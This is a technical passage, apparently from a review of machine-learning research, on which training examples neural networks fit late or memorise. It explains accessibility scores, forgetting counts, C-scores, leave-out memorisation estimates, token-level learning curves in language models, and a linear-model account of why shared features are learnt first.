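In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) trained many copies of a network and calculated the share of copies that classified each image correctly at each epoch. An image's accessibility score is the average of this share over all epochs. An image that every copy learns early has a score close to 1.

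Their chance comparison is more demanding than shuffled updates, because it assumes networks that are just as accurate as the real ones but make their mistakes independently. If 27 such networks each classified half the images correctly, about half of the networks would usually be right about any one image. All 27 would be right about a given image with a probability of 1 in 2²⁷, or about 1 in 134 million, so this would probably not happen even once among ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. It happened constantly with 27 real copies of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. From the first few epochs, nearly all the copies classified most images correctly or nearly all classified them wrongly. As training went on, images moved from the second group to the first, with few in between at any time.

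The order largely survives a change of network. The correlations between accessibility scores on ImageNet were:

| Networks compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and more copies of ResNet-50 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-50 and DenseNet | 0.97 |
| ResNet-50 and AlexNet | 0.87 |

AlexNet is far less accurate than the other two, with an error rate of 45% against 24% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 first learnt the images that AlexNet could learn, then learnt others. An image that a weak network never fits may therefore be one that a stronger network fits late. Toneva and colleagues similarly found reasonably strong agreement between the CIFAR-10 images that were unforgettable for a small convolutional network and those that were unforgettable for a ResNet-18.

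Hacohen and colleagues also split a training set at random and trained a separate group of networks on each part. The groups learnt a shared set of test images in almost the same order. An image's place in the order therefore depends mostly on the general kind of data and much less on which particular images are in the training set. Networks trained on text also shared an order, as shown by 100 networks that learnt to tag programming questions with the right language.

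The shared order disappeared, however, when the researchers gave every image a random label. The networks still reached 100% training accuracy, but each memorised the images in its own order. The shared order also broke down for some artificial data, including points from two heavily overlapping clouds. The random-label result helps to explain why networks fit wrongly labelled examples late in a mostly correct dataset, where each wrong label conflicts with the same similar, correctly labelled images in every run. When all the labels are random, they have no consistent majority to conflict with.

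The images alone don't determine the order. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers and is not a neural network, learnt CIFAR-10 in a noticeably different order from the neural networks, with a correlation of only 0.35. When the researchers gave it features from a pretrained network instead of pixels, its accuracy rose sharply, but the correlation fell to 0.05. The correlation should have been higher if atypical images were hard for any learning method. Whether an image is atypical depends partly on the features a method uses and how it combines them.

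### Vision transformers

Most of these results come from convolutional networks. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and let every patch influence the processing of every other, so unlike convolutional networks, they can combine distant parts of a picture from the first layer. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) still reports that, across CIFAR as a whole, two transformers had the same skewed pattern of label memorisation as convolutional networks, with a small share of images memorised strongly.

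For individual images there is a real difference. Daga and Ramu fine-tuned a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, DeiT-Small, on two datasets, one of retinal scans and one of photographs of 200 bird species. They used ten seeds for each combination and scored each image by how fast the network tended to forget it. These are the average rank correlations between single runs:

| Dataset | Two ResNet-18 runs | Two DeiT-Small runs | One run of each |
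|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Birds | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

All of these are far below Hacohen and colleagues' figures, mainly because those were averages over many networks and these are single runs. Noise in each run lowers the correlation between them. A standard correction divides the correlation between the two designs by the square root of the product of the correlations within each:

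0.30 / √(0.45 × 0.59) ≈ 0.58

For the birds, the result is a little under 0.5. So noise accounts for roughly 35% to 40% of the shortfall from perfect agreement, and the rest comes from a difference between the two networks or the way they were trained. The transformer's runs were shorter, but the gap remained when Daga and Ramu cut all the runs to the same length. The two networks also used different batch sizes on the birds, which could explain some of the gap. Corrections like this need enough repeated runs to estimate the noise, and *Measured or Real?* (2026) argues that it is legitimate not to correct when there are too few.

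Fine-tuning also produces fewer unlearnt or forgotten images to track than training from scratch. The networks had already learnt general visual features from ImageNet, and at most 1.6% of the images were never learnt in any of the four combinations. After learning an image, ResNet-18 never forgot it in about 55% of cases, and the transformer in about 76%. A forgotten image had a 47% to 70% chance of being recovered in the next epoch, so a typical lapse lasted one or two epochs. An image misclassified at a single checkpoint, even a late one, may well have been classified correctly just before it.

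### How many runs does a reliable ranking need?

If differences between runs are independent noise, averaging should remove them at a predictable rate. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists developed to work out how long a test has to be, gives the expected correlation between two averages of *k* runs each when single runs have a correlation of *r*:

correlation between averages = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

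For Toneva and colleagues' *r* = 0.892 and five runs in each group, the formula gives 0.976, exactly what they measured. Applying it in reverse shows roughly how many runs each measure needs. The formula is only approximate for the last two rows, which use rank correlations.

| Measure and data | Correlation between two runs | Runs needed for 0.90 | Runs needed for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting count, CIFAR-10 (Toneva and colleagues) | 0.89 | 2 | 3 |
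| Confidence or variability, WinoGrande (Swayamdipta and colleagues) | 0.75 | 3 | 7 |
| First epoch learnt, DeiT-Small on retinal scans (Daga and Ramu) | 0.72 | 4 | 8 |
| Forgetting count, ResNet-18 on birds (Daga and Ramu) | 0.37 | 16 | 33 |

Three to five runs are enough for a good overall ranking when a network trains from scratch on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning can take many more if the measure is forgetting, because the network forgets so few images. The first epoch in which the network gets an image right was a more reproducible measure than forgetting in three of Daga and Ramu's four combinations.

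A good overall ranking can still be unreliable for individual images. If the scores follow a bell curve and two sets of runs have a correlation of 0.976, the typical image will move by around 4% of the dataset between the two rankings, or about 2,000 places out of 50,000. About 7% of the images will switch between the easy half and the hard half of the dataset. Many ordinary images have such similar scores that a small change moves an image past thousands of others.

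This is roughly what Kwok and colleagues found when they compared two averages of five runs each. Depending on the score used to split the images in half, 5% to 20% of them fell in different halves under the two averages. The 95% limit on an image's change in rank was between 10% and 40% of the dataset, much larger than the median change. These shifts hardly matter when testing whether late images as a group contain more wrong labels, but five runs are too few to decide whether to delete a particular image unless its score is extreme.

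Using more difficulty measures does not make up for having too few runs. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, a single common scale accounted for about 85% of the variation between images in eleven or so difficulty scores, which suggests the scores mostly measure the same thing. But combining them into one score did not make the ranking any steadier. An image's forgetting count and the time when the network learnt it for good also agreed more closely within a single run than their averages over many runs did. The same chance events affected both measures, so their agreement in one run is not independent confirmation.

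The label "never fitted" is especially sensitive to how researchers combine runs. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines a recent version of this label, in which researchers train a language model on problems with checkable answers and call a problem unlearnable if the model still hardly ever solves it. Of 292 candidate problems, between 145 and 150 counted as unlearnable in any single run. Combining all five runs by a published rule gave 74, and a different rule gave 228.

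Most of that instability came from testing the model on too few answers. Two tests of the same trained model produced lists with an overlap of 0.80, where 1 means identical, while lists from models with different seeds had an overlap of 0.75. An image classifier without augmentation doesn't have this source of noise, because it gives the same prediction for an image every time. But the list still depends just as much on the rule used to make it. Counting only images that no run ever fitted gives a shorter list than counting those that at least one run failed to fit.

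### Language models that read each text once

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Pre-training, the main stage of training, usually presents most passages to the model about once. A passage presented only once cannot have a history such as 010101. The model makes its prediction before it has trained on the passage, so the prediction measures what the model learnt from other text.

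Researchers therefore set aside a fixed sample of text and measure the loss on each of its tokens using copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The model never trains on this sample, so a late drop in a token's loss here means that the model has learnt a useful pattern from other passages, not that it has memorised this one. This method therefore cannot detect label memorisation.

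*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) followed a million tokens through five pre-training runs. The loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly, and did so at similar points in different runs. The models learnt common tokens earlier than rare ones and were less likely to forget them.

A larger study, by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked tokens while a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens. They summarised each token's history with an S-shaped curve:

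loss at step *t* ≈ final loss + drop × [1 − *σ*(*λ*(*t* − *τ*))], where *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The learning time *τ* is the step at which half of the drop has happened, and *λ* sets how sudden the drop is. *τ* serves the same purpose as the epoch in which an image is learnt for good, but it doesn't depend on an arbitrary line between right and wrong. The researchers also let the curve rise, to cover tokens that the model forgot. In three runs with different seeds, the drops for example tokens came at similar times.

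On average, the model learned rare tokens later than common ones, which fits the idea that atypical examples are learned late. It also tended to learn computer code later than general prose, and to be late in learning tokens that it could predict well only with a long stretch of preceding text. Needing long context is a different kind of difficulty from rarity, because even a common word can be learned late if the clue to it is several hundred tokens earlier.

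Some tokens never improve. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, took a language model with about a billion weights that had already been through pre-training and gave it another 15 billion tokens of mathematical text. They tested it after every billion on about 320,000 held-out tokens, which fell into four groups:

| Loss during the extra training | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Low throughout | 51% |
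| High, then low | 26% |
| Low, then high | 12% |
| High throughout | 11% |

The last group, about 35,000 tokens, is the nearest equivalent to images that a network never fits. Lin and colleagues think most of these tokens are inherently uncertain. Text often has no single right continuation. If 1% of sentences that begin "My sister's name is" continue with "Anna", a perfect model would give "Anna" a probability of 0.01, and its loss on that token would be −log 0.01, or about 4.6. An image classifier with that loss on a photograph would be making a confident mistake, but training on other text could not improve the perfect model's prediction.

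Uncertainty probably doesn't account for all of them. Lin and colleagues found that many of the tokens whose loss kept fluctuating were noisy text, which is closer to a wrong label. Some of the 11% may only have needed a larger model or more training, as 15 billion tokens is a small fraction of the 300 billion in Wang and colleagues' main run, and that model was still learning new tokens late in training.

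## Retraining without the example

A training history shows when a network fitted an example, but not whether it had to train on that example to predict its label. To find out, researchers retrain the network without the example and check whether it still predicts the label.

### Leaving out one image at a time

Label memorisation is the difference between two probabilities:

label memorisation of (*x*, *y*) = P(network trained on the whole set predicts *y* for *x*) − P(network trained on the set without (*x*, *y*) predicts *y* for *x*)

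These are probabilities because runs with different seeds produce different networks. One pair of runs can only give a difference of −1, 0 or 1, so each image needs many runs. Feldman and Zhang point out that reducing the error to about 0.1 takes around 100 runs per image, or 5 million runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. In *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025), Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-100 in about ten minutes. At that speed, 5 million runs would take one machine about 95 years.

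### Using every network for every image

Feldman and Zhang got round this by leaving out many images at once:

1. Choose a random 70% of the training set and train a network on it.
2. Record the network's prediction for every image, including the 30% it did not train on.
3. Repeat with a new random 70% until there are 4,000 networks.
4. For each image, compare the networks that trained on it with those that did not, and subtract one success rate from the other.

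Each image is in about 2,800 of the 4,000 subsets and missing from about 1,200. Take three imaginary images:

| Image | Correct when included | Correct when left out | Label memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 10% | 0.89 |
| B | 99% | 85% | 0.14 |
| C | 3% | 2% | 0.01 |

Suppose that networks fit both A and B only near the end of training. The networks have memorised only A. Most networks that never trained on B still predict its label, so they must have learnt the relevant pattern from other images, and that pattern may take a long time to learn. C has the lowest score because networks hardly ever fit it, even when they train on it.

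Feldman and Zhang proved that with 4,000 runs, the typical error in a score is at most about 0.035. For ImageNet they could do only 2,000 runs, which raises the bound to about 0.05.

The method's scores tend to be higher than the formula's, because the networks train on less data and each image has fewer similar images to support it. Mean label memorisation equals the gap between training and test accuracy, so test accuracy can be used to estimate the size of this effect on CIFAR-100. Networks trained on 70% of the images reached 72.3% test accuracy, compared with about 76% for the full set. If both groups of networks fitted all their training images, mean memorisation was about 0.28 with the subsets and 0.24 with the full set.

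Kozal and colleagues checked a version of the estimator against the original definition by leaving out 150 CIFAR-100 images one at a time. The correlation was 0.76. They trained only one network without each image, so the leave-one-out scores were very noisy, and the true agreement is probably better.

Feldman and Zhang also tried training a network once on all of CIFAR-100 and then retraining only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 images with a score above 0.25, whereas full retraining found 18,099. The earlier layers had already trained on the images left out of each subset.

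### What networks memorise

Those 18,099 images are 36% of the CIFAR-100 training set. Images with scores near 0 were clearly typical of their class, while those near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled. A high score therefore indicates that the network didn't learn an image's label from the other images, but it doesn't identify the reason.

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) looked at which parts of an image a network memorises. One of the most memorised cats in CIFAR-10 is correctly labelled but looks like a frog, and the network memorised the pixels around its belly. The paper also describes a correctly labelled dog that looks like a horse. The network memorised the dog's body but did not need to memorise its head, which is typical of a dog.

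*Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) measured which CIFAR-10 images networks memorise most when trained without labels, and found a high overlap with the images that score highest on Feldman's measure. Wrong labels can't affect these networks, so much of the overlap must come from the pictures themselves, although annotators are also more likely to mislabel unusual pictures.

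If many memorised images are valid but rare, removing them should lower test accuracy. Removing the most memorised 32% of ImageNet images lowered the accuracy of Feldman and Zhang's networks by only about 0.8 points more than removing a random 32%. This gap is probably smaller than the real contrast between memorised and easy images, because the random group contains about a third of the memorised images and the memorised group contains mislabelled images that don't help the network.

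### Pairs of training and test images

Feldman's theory makes a more specific prediction: a memorised example of a rare subtype should help the network classify other examples of that subtype. The same networks can test this, because researchers can also check their predictions on test images:

influence of training image *i* on test image *j* = P(correct on *j* with *i* in the training set) − P(correct on *j* without *i*)

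Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. CIFAR-100 has 5 million same-class pairs, so a lower threshold would have let in many pairs by chance. They tested the threshold with two separate batches of 2,000 networks, which produced 1,095 and 1,062 pairs. About 82% of the pairs in each list were also in the other.

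| Dataset | Pairs | Test images in the pairs | Share of test set | Test images with only one strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

The last column matters most, because Feldman's argument for memorising outliers too rests on subtypes with a single training example.

The researchers then removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000, and retrained the network 100 times. Average test accuracy fell 2.54 points, from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points. The removed images had therefore improved accuracy almost entirely on those 888 test images.

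Some of this benefit is an artefact of how people collected the photographs. When the influence was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near duplicates or came from the same set of photographs, and CIFAR-100 has many near duplicates. Memorising a photograph's label helps when the test set contains nearly the same photograph, but it would not help in this way with new images from elsewhere.

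More than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were similar-looking images from different sources, as the theory predicts. The near duplicates may still account for a good part of the 2.54 points, because each has a large effect. If influence averaged 0.55 in the top fifth of the CIFAR-100 pairs and 0.22 in the rest, the top fifth would contribute almost 40% of the total.

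Feldman and Zhang also picked the training images for their effect on this test set. On a new test set of 10,000 photographs, these images would probably matter less and other memorised images would matter more. The experiment is good evidence that single training examples can determine the prediction for similar images, but 2.54 points is not a reliable estimate of how much the removed images improve accuracy in general.

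### When the copies are in the training set

Near duplicates within the training set cause the opposite problem, because they hide memorisation. Suppose an odd image has one copy in the training set, and a network labels both correctly if it trained on either. When the original is missing from a random 70% subset, the copy is there 70% of the time:

label memorisation = 1 − 0.7 = 0.3

With four copies, the chance that all of them are missing along with the original is 0.3⁴, so the score falls to about 0.008, as low as that of the most ordinary school bus.

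In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained a language model 1,000 times on random selections from 1,500 questions and answers. Some answers were unique, while others came in five versions that differed by a single token. Leaving out a unique answer raised its loss by 1.41 on average, but leaving out one of the five versions raised that version's loss by only 0.50. The models had nevertheless learnt the repeated answers much better, scoring 0.36 on these and 0.07 on the unique ones on a 0-to-1 measure of how closely their output matched the true answer.

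Meeus and colleagues found the same pattern in CIFAR-10. For one image, training on the image itself had an influence of 0.6680, and training on a near duplicate had an influence of 0.6681. If a late-fitted image has a low memorisation score, it is worth checking for copies before concluding that the network has learnt a general pattern.

### The consistency score

Label memorisation also fails to separate images B and C in the table above, although networks find one much harder than the other. The consistency score, or C-score, does separate them, because it uses only networks that did not train on the image:

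C-score of (*x*, *y*) = average over training-set sizes *n* of P(network trained on *n* other examples predicts *y* for *x*)

At a training-set size of 70%, this probability is the value in the "correct when left out" column: 0.10 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.02 for C. If networks always fit an image when they train on it, its label memorisation at that size is one minus this probability.

Jiang and colleagues used nine subset sizes, from 10% to 90% of the training set, and trained 2,000 networks at each size. A direct calculation for CIFAR-10, with separate networks for every image and every size, would have taken more than 2 trillion networks. ImageNet required too much computation even with the shared method, so they used only 70% subsets for it.

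They averaged over training-set sizes because at any single size many images have scores tied near 0 or 1. Two images may both be classified correctly 99% of the time when networks train on 90% of CIFAR-10, but one may reach that rate with only a tenth of the data while the other needs half. The single size that ranked images most like the averaged score was 10% for MNIST, 30% for CIFAR-10 and 40–50% for CIFAR-100, so harder datasets needed more data to distinguish between images.

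More data hardly helped networks predict the labels of the lowest-ranked images. Even networks trained on 90% of the data rarely predicted these labels, and sometimes did worse than guessing. Jiang and colleagues marked some of these images as possibly mislabelled, some as ambiguous and others as atypical. With ambiguous images, extra data can make the network more likely to choose the other plausible class.

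C-scores for CIFAR-10 were similar across four convolutional networks, with rank correlations above 0.91. Measures of how many other images had similar pixel values predicted the C-score poorly, with a rank correlation of at most about 0.15. Measures based on similarity in the network's last hidden layer predicted it better, particularly when they took account of whether the neighbours had the same label. An atypical example is therefore unusual in the features that the network uses, and may have ordinary colours and outlines.

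### How closely late fitting tracks memorisation

Calculating C-scores requires training thousands of networks, but Jiang and colleagues found that a single training run can produce nearly the same ranking. They averaged the probability that the network gave to each image's label from the start of training up to a given epoch. On CIFAR-10, this cumulative confidence reached a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the C-score. Forgetting counts did slightly worse and took longer to reach their best correlation, because a network can't forget an image until it has learnt it.

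The two quantities match closely even though one describes how a network fits an image during training and the other describes networks that never trained on it. Jiang and colleagues' explanation is that images with shared patterns push the weights in similar directions, so the network learns them quickly and could also have predicted any one of them from the rest.

Kozal and colleagues recorded the training step from which a network classified each CIFAR-100 image correctly for the rest of training, and compared it with the image's subsampled memorisation score. The rank correlation was 0.83, so images fitted late tend to be memorised, but with many exceptions. If both measures followed a bell curve, only about 60% of the tenth of images fitted last would be in the most memorised tenth.

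Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, found that label memorisation scores on CIFAR-100 have two peaks, with most images near 0 or near 1. Cumulative confidence can rank images in much the same order as these scores, but it has only one peak, at the high end, so it doesn't show where to draw a line between memorised and unmemorised images.

Another measure that takes little compute averages the loss over all epochs instead of the probability. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes this as an efficient substitute for the memorisation score. The mean loss gives much more weight to confident mistakes than the mean probability does. Suppose a network gives one image's label a probability of 0.5 in each of two epochs, and another image's label 0.01 in the first epoch and 0.99 in the second.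 The mean probability is 0.5 for both images, but the mean loss is 0.7 for the first image and 2.3 for the second.

The training method affects how late networks learn the hard images. Jiang and colleagues grouped CIFAR-10 images by C-score and tracked each group under two methods, stochastic gradient descent with a large learning rate that they cut in stages, and Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Under both methods, networks generally learnt the high-scoring groups first. With gradient descent, they barely learnt the lowest group while the learning rate was large. With Adam, the gaps between groups were smaller and training converged sooner, but test accuracy was 92.97%, compared with 95.14% for gradient descent.

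Jiang and colleagues suggest that the delay helps because the network learns the strongest patterns thoroughly before it deals with exceptions. That is plausible, but two training runs that differ in other ways can't establish it. The result does show that an image can be fitted very late under one method and only slightly late under another while keeping roughly the same place in the order of fitting.

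They also tested how well slow learning picks out wrong labels. After giving random labels to 25% of the CIFAR-10 training set, they trained a network and took the 25% of images with the lowest cumulative confidence. More than 95% of these were images whose labels they had changed. Cumulative accuracy worked about as well, while forgetting counts were not competitive. (The test used these training measures, not the C-score itself.)

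The result is impressive, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers knew how many labels were wrong, and a random label usually has nothing to do with the picture. If wrong labels had been rare, most of the images learned slowest would have had correct labels.

### Removing the easiest and the hardest images

If a network can predict an image's label from the other images, training without that image should barely affect its accuracy. Toneva and colleagues tested this by removing CIFAR-10 images in order of how often a network had forgotten them, starting with those it never forgot, and retraining from scratch. They could remove 30% of the images with no real change in test accuracy, and 35% with a loss of less than 0.2 points. Removing images at random lowered accuracy quickly. On MNIST they could remove up to 80%.

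Ranking the examples requires a full training run, so it saves no time if the same network is then trained only once more. But a ranking from a ResNet-18, which took two hours to train, was also used to remove 30% of the data for a larger network, which took eight hours. The larger network stayed close to its best accuracy.

Toneva and colleagues then removed blocks of 5,000 images, each with more forgetting events than the last. For most of the range, removing blocks with more forgetting reduced accuracy more. But removing the most forgotten images reduced accuracy less than removing somewhat less forgotten ones. Toneva and colleagues suggest that some of the most forgotten images harm accuracy, possibly because they are outliers or have wrong labels.

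Jiang and colleagues found a clearer case of this on SVHN, the dataset of house numbers. As they removed the images with the lowest C-scores, test accuracy rose at first, then fell after about 10,000 removals. Mislabelled images were mostly at the very bottom of the ranking, and rare images with correct labels came just above them. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer wrong labels, removing the lowest-ranked images was no better than removing random ones.

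The best images to remove depend on how clean the labels are, and a difficulty ranking alone doesn't separate mislabelled images from useful rare ones. Removing the easiest images is much safer, at least in datasets with many similar images.

Easy images seem to teach a network less about hard ones than hard images teach it about easy ones, as in Toneva and colleagues' alternating training. In *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation*, Liu, Lin and Jaggi (2021) trained one network on easy CIFAR-10 images and another on the same number of hard ones. The network trained on easy images fitted them quickly but improved only slightly on the hard ones. The network trained on hard images learnt more slowly but improved a lot on both sets.

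The images had been sorted with a method that estimates memorisation from a single training run. It splits the network's units into two groups in a different way for each image, and only one group trains on that image. The difference in loss between the groups is used to estimate the difference between a network trained with the image and one trained without it. Each group is smaller than the full network, so the scores are for a somewhat different model.

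Kozal and colleagues studied networks that learn new classes in stages and can store only a limited number of old images to train on again. When storage was small, keeping ordinary images mattered more than keeping those the network had learnt late, but the late-learnt images became more valuable as storage grew. The late group excluded images that the network never fitted, which probably kept out some of the worst labelling errors.

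### Networks of different sizes

Whether a network has to memorise an image also depends on what else it can learn. Lukasik and colleagues measured label memorisation for CIFAR-100 in ResNets with 8 to 110 layers, using 400 random subsets for each size. Average memorisation rose up to 20 layers, as the networks fitted more of their training images, and then fell slightly. By 20 layers the networks already fitted almost every training image, but their accuracy on images left out of training was still improving with depth.

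On ImageNet, average memorisation rose with network size throughout the range tested. These networks came from a different family, and none was large enough to fit the whole training set.

The averages hide large differences between images. Lukasik and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-100 images by how memorisation changed as the networks got deeper, ignoring changes below a chosen minimum:

| Label memorisation in deeper networks | Share of images (minimum change 0.05) | Share of images (minimum change 0.1) |
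|---|---|---|
| Roughly constant | 24.3% | 39.5% |
| Rises, then falls | 31.6% | 18.7% |
| Rises | 17.5% | 29.8% |
| Falls | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| Other | 12.1% | 1.6% |

Images with constant scores were mostly easy ones that no network had to memorise. Those with falling scores, or scores that rose and then fell, tended to be hard but correctly labelled. A larger network can apparently learn patterns that cover these images, so it no longer has to memorise them.

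The images with rising scores were often mislabelled or showed more than one thing, such as a photograph labelled "sunflower" that also contained a bee. When the deepest network had not trained on these images, its predictions for them were arguably as reasonable as the given labels. The better a network gets at recognising what is in such an image, the less likely it is to predict the given label without having trained on that image.

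This suggests a way to separate hard but valid examples from doubtful labels, which a score from a single network can't do. It needs more testing, because Lukasik and colleagues described each group by looking through examples themselves. Group sizes also depend heavily on the minimum change. Using 0.1 instead of 0.05 changes the share with rising scores from 17.5% to 29.8%.

They also tested distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce a large one's outputs instead of the original labels. Distillation reduced the small network's memorisation and raised its test accuracy. In one comparison, 97% of the images it memorised less had rising scores. That fits the long-tail account, which predicts a benefit from memorising rare, correctly labelled examples but not from memorising wrong labels.

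### Suppressing memorisation

Removing an image takes away everything the network could learn from it, including patterns it shares with other images. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) instead kept all the images and tried to stop the network from memorising them.

The researchers gave each training image a second, meaningless label, which stayed the same throughout training. For ImageNet, they used 100,000 of these labels. An extra output layer learnt to predict them from the features the network used for its normal task. By the end of training it got about 70% right, so the features contained enough detail to identify many individual images. The researchers then added a penalty that pushed the network towards features from which the extra layer could not predict these labels.

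The effect on test accuracy depended on the data:

- On the whole of ImageNet, accuracy rose by 1.5 points, to 68.5%.
- On smaller portions of ImageNet, the penalty did not help.
- On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell, both for a convolutional network and for a vision transformer.
- On ImageNet with added wrong labels, accuracy rose substantially.
- On a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few images, the network could no longer predict the rare classes correctly.

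Becker and colleagues conclude that memorisation helps when a dataset has too few examples of some kinds of image. Suppressing memorisation pushes the network towards patterns that hold across a class when there are plenty of examples, but when there are too few, the only patterns they share may be accidental.

The results for CIFAR-100 and the rare classes support the long-tail account. The gain on the whole of ImageNet is harder to reconcile with Feldman and Zhang's finding that highly memorised ImageNet images help more than random ones, but the two teams measured different things. A network may have features that identify a particular photograph of a school bus without having memorised its label by Feldman's definition, because it could easily have predicted "school bus" without training on that photograph.

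It is also unclear how much memorisation the penalty prevented. When Becker and colleagues applied it only to the last of the transformer's 12 layers, the earlier layers became better at identifying individual images. Applying it to all 12 suppressed memorisation throughout but no longer improved test accuracy. The accuracy gain disappeared when they reshuffled the meaningless labels every epoch, so it was not a general side effect of the penalty. But it may have come from moving memorisation to earlier layers rather than reducing it.

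Becker and colleagues' experiment with rare classes also doesn't show how the penalty affects atypical images in common classes. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) argues that atypicality, not frequency alone, defines the long tail. A strangely written three in MNIST, for example, belongs to the tail even though the dataset has thousands of threes.

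Memorised examples may also help in combination, which Feldman and Zhang's search for pairs was not designed to detect. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* proves that a simple linear model can use rare features memorised from separate training examples to classify a new example that combines them, even if that combination never occurred in training. Experiments with neural networks on simple data showed the same effect, though its strength depended on the network's design. Such a test example would depend on several training examples, so it would not be among those that Feldman and Zhang counted as influenced by a single training example.

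## Why some examples are fitted late, and when memorising them helps

The experiments so far show that networks fit much the same images late in every run and memorise many of them, but they don't explain why. A linear model is simple enough that we can calculate its order of learning exactly. The calculation also shows how a wrong label, an atypical input and an ambiguous input should differ during training, and when they should look the same.

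### Shared features come first

A linear model multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. Here the two classes have labels +1 and −1, and the sign of the model's output is its prediction. An example's error is its label minus the output, and the squared loss is half the sum of the squared errors. All weights start at zero.

At each step of gradient descent, every example moves the weights by *η* × its error × its features, where *η* is the learning rate. This changes the output for every other example in proportion to the overlap between the two inputs, meaning the sum of the products of their features. If *K* is the table of overlaps between all pairs of examples, one step does this to the list of errors:

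new errors = old errors − *η* × *K* × old errors

Some patterns of error across the examples keep their shape under this step and only shrink. These are the eigenvectors of *K*, and each has an eigenvalue *λ* that sets how fast it shrinks. Every step multiplies the pattern by 1 − *ηλ*, so after *t* small steps:

remaining error = starting error × (1 − *ηλ*)ᵗ ≈ starting error × exp(−*ηλt*)

Patterns with a large eigenvalue *λ* vanish first. An eigenvalue is large when many examples share a feature and need the same change to its weight, because their contributions add up. The model therefore learns what many examples share before what is specific to a single example.

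### Four examples in a linear model

Suppose the inputs come in groups of 100. All the inputs in a group share one feature of squared size 1, and each also has a private feature of squared size 0.01 that no other input has. Two members of a group overlap by 1, and each overlaps itself by 1.01. This gives each group two eigenvalues:

- 100.01 for the pattern in which all 100 errors are equal
- 0.01 for any pattern in which the errors add up to zero

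If *m* is the average label in the group, the output for a member with label *y* is:

output = *m* × (1 − e^(−100.01*t*)) + (*y* − *m*) × (1 − e^(−0.01*t*))

Time *t* is now in units of 1/*η*, so the number of steps is *t* divided by the learning rate *η*. A lone atypical input has the same two features but belongs to no group, so it has a single eigenvalue of 1.01. The table shows the output as a share of the target, and negative values mean the model predicts the other class.

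| Example | *t* = 0.1 | *t* = 10 | *t* = 100 | Reaches half its target at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical (all 100 labels agree) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.007 |
| Lone atypical | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.7 |
| Ambiguous (labels split 50–50) | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 69 |
| Mislabelled (1 of 100) | −0.98 | −0.79 | 0.27 | 138 |

With a learning rate of 0.001, the typical example is halfway fitted after about 7 steps, the lone example after about 690 and the ambiguous example after about 69,000. The model at first confidently predicts the opposite of the mislabelled example's given label, because it has learnt the shared feature from the other 99 examples. Its output for the mislabelled example changes sign at *t* = 100 × ln 1.98, or about 68.

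The two examples are fitted at almost the same time (68 and 69), so the time of fitting can't distinguish a wrong label from an ambiguous input. The model's earlier outputs can, because for most of training they strongly favour another class for the mislabelled example but stay close to zero for the ambiguous one. In the calculation, the ambiguous example's output has the right sign from the start, but it is so small that the randomness of real training could easily flip the sign back and forth.

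These signatures fail in several cases:

- A correctly labelled dog that looks like a horse may share its main feature with the horses. If only its private feature sets it apart, its history is identical to that of a mislabelled horse.
- If a lone input has a wrong label, no other example contradicts it. The model fits it at 0.7, as early as a lone input with a correct label.
- If the lone input's features have a total squared size of only 0.01, it gets halfway at 69, like an ambiguous example.
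- When more of a group's labels are wrong, the model fits them sooner. The sign changes at about 47 if 20% are wrong and at about 18 if 40% are.

### How far this carries over to networks

The linear model accounts for Chatterjee and Zielinski's finding that late images take no more steps to fit than early ones when a network trains on each image alone. Every input in the model has an eigenvalue of 1.01 when it is alone, so whether it is fitted early or late depends on its group.

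For small changes in its weights, a neural network behaves roughly like a linear model whose features are the sensitivities of its output to each weight. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, calculated these sensitivities for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and automobiles, using a network with about 270,000 weights. Only 10 to 20 singular values of the sensitivity matrix were more than a tenth of the largest. Each pattern of error shrinks at a rate proportional to the square of its singular value, so all the other patterns would shrink at least 100 times more slowly than the fastest. The distribution of singular values looked fairly similar before and after training.

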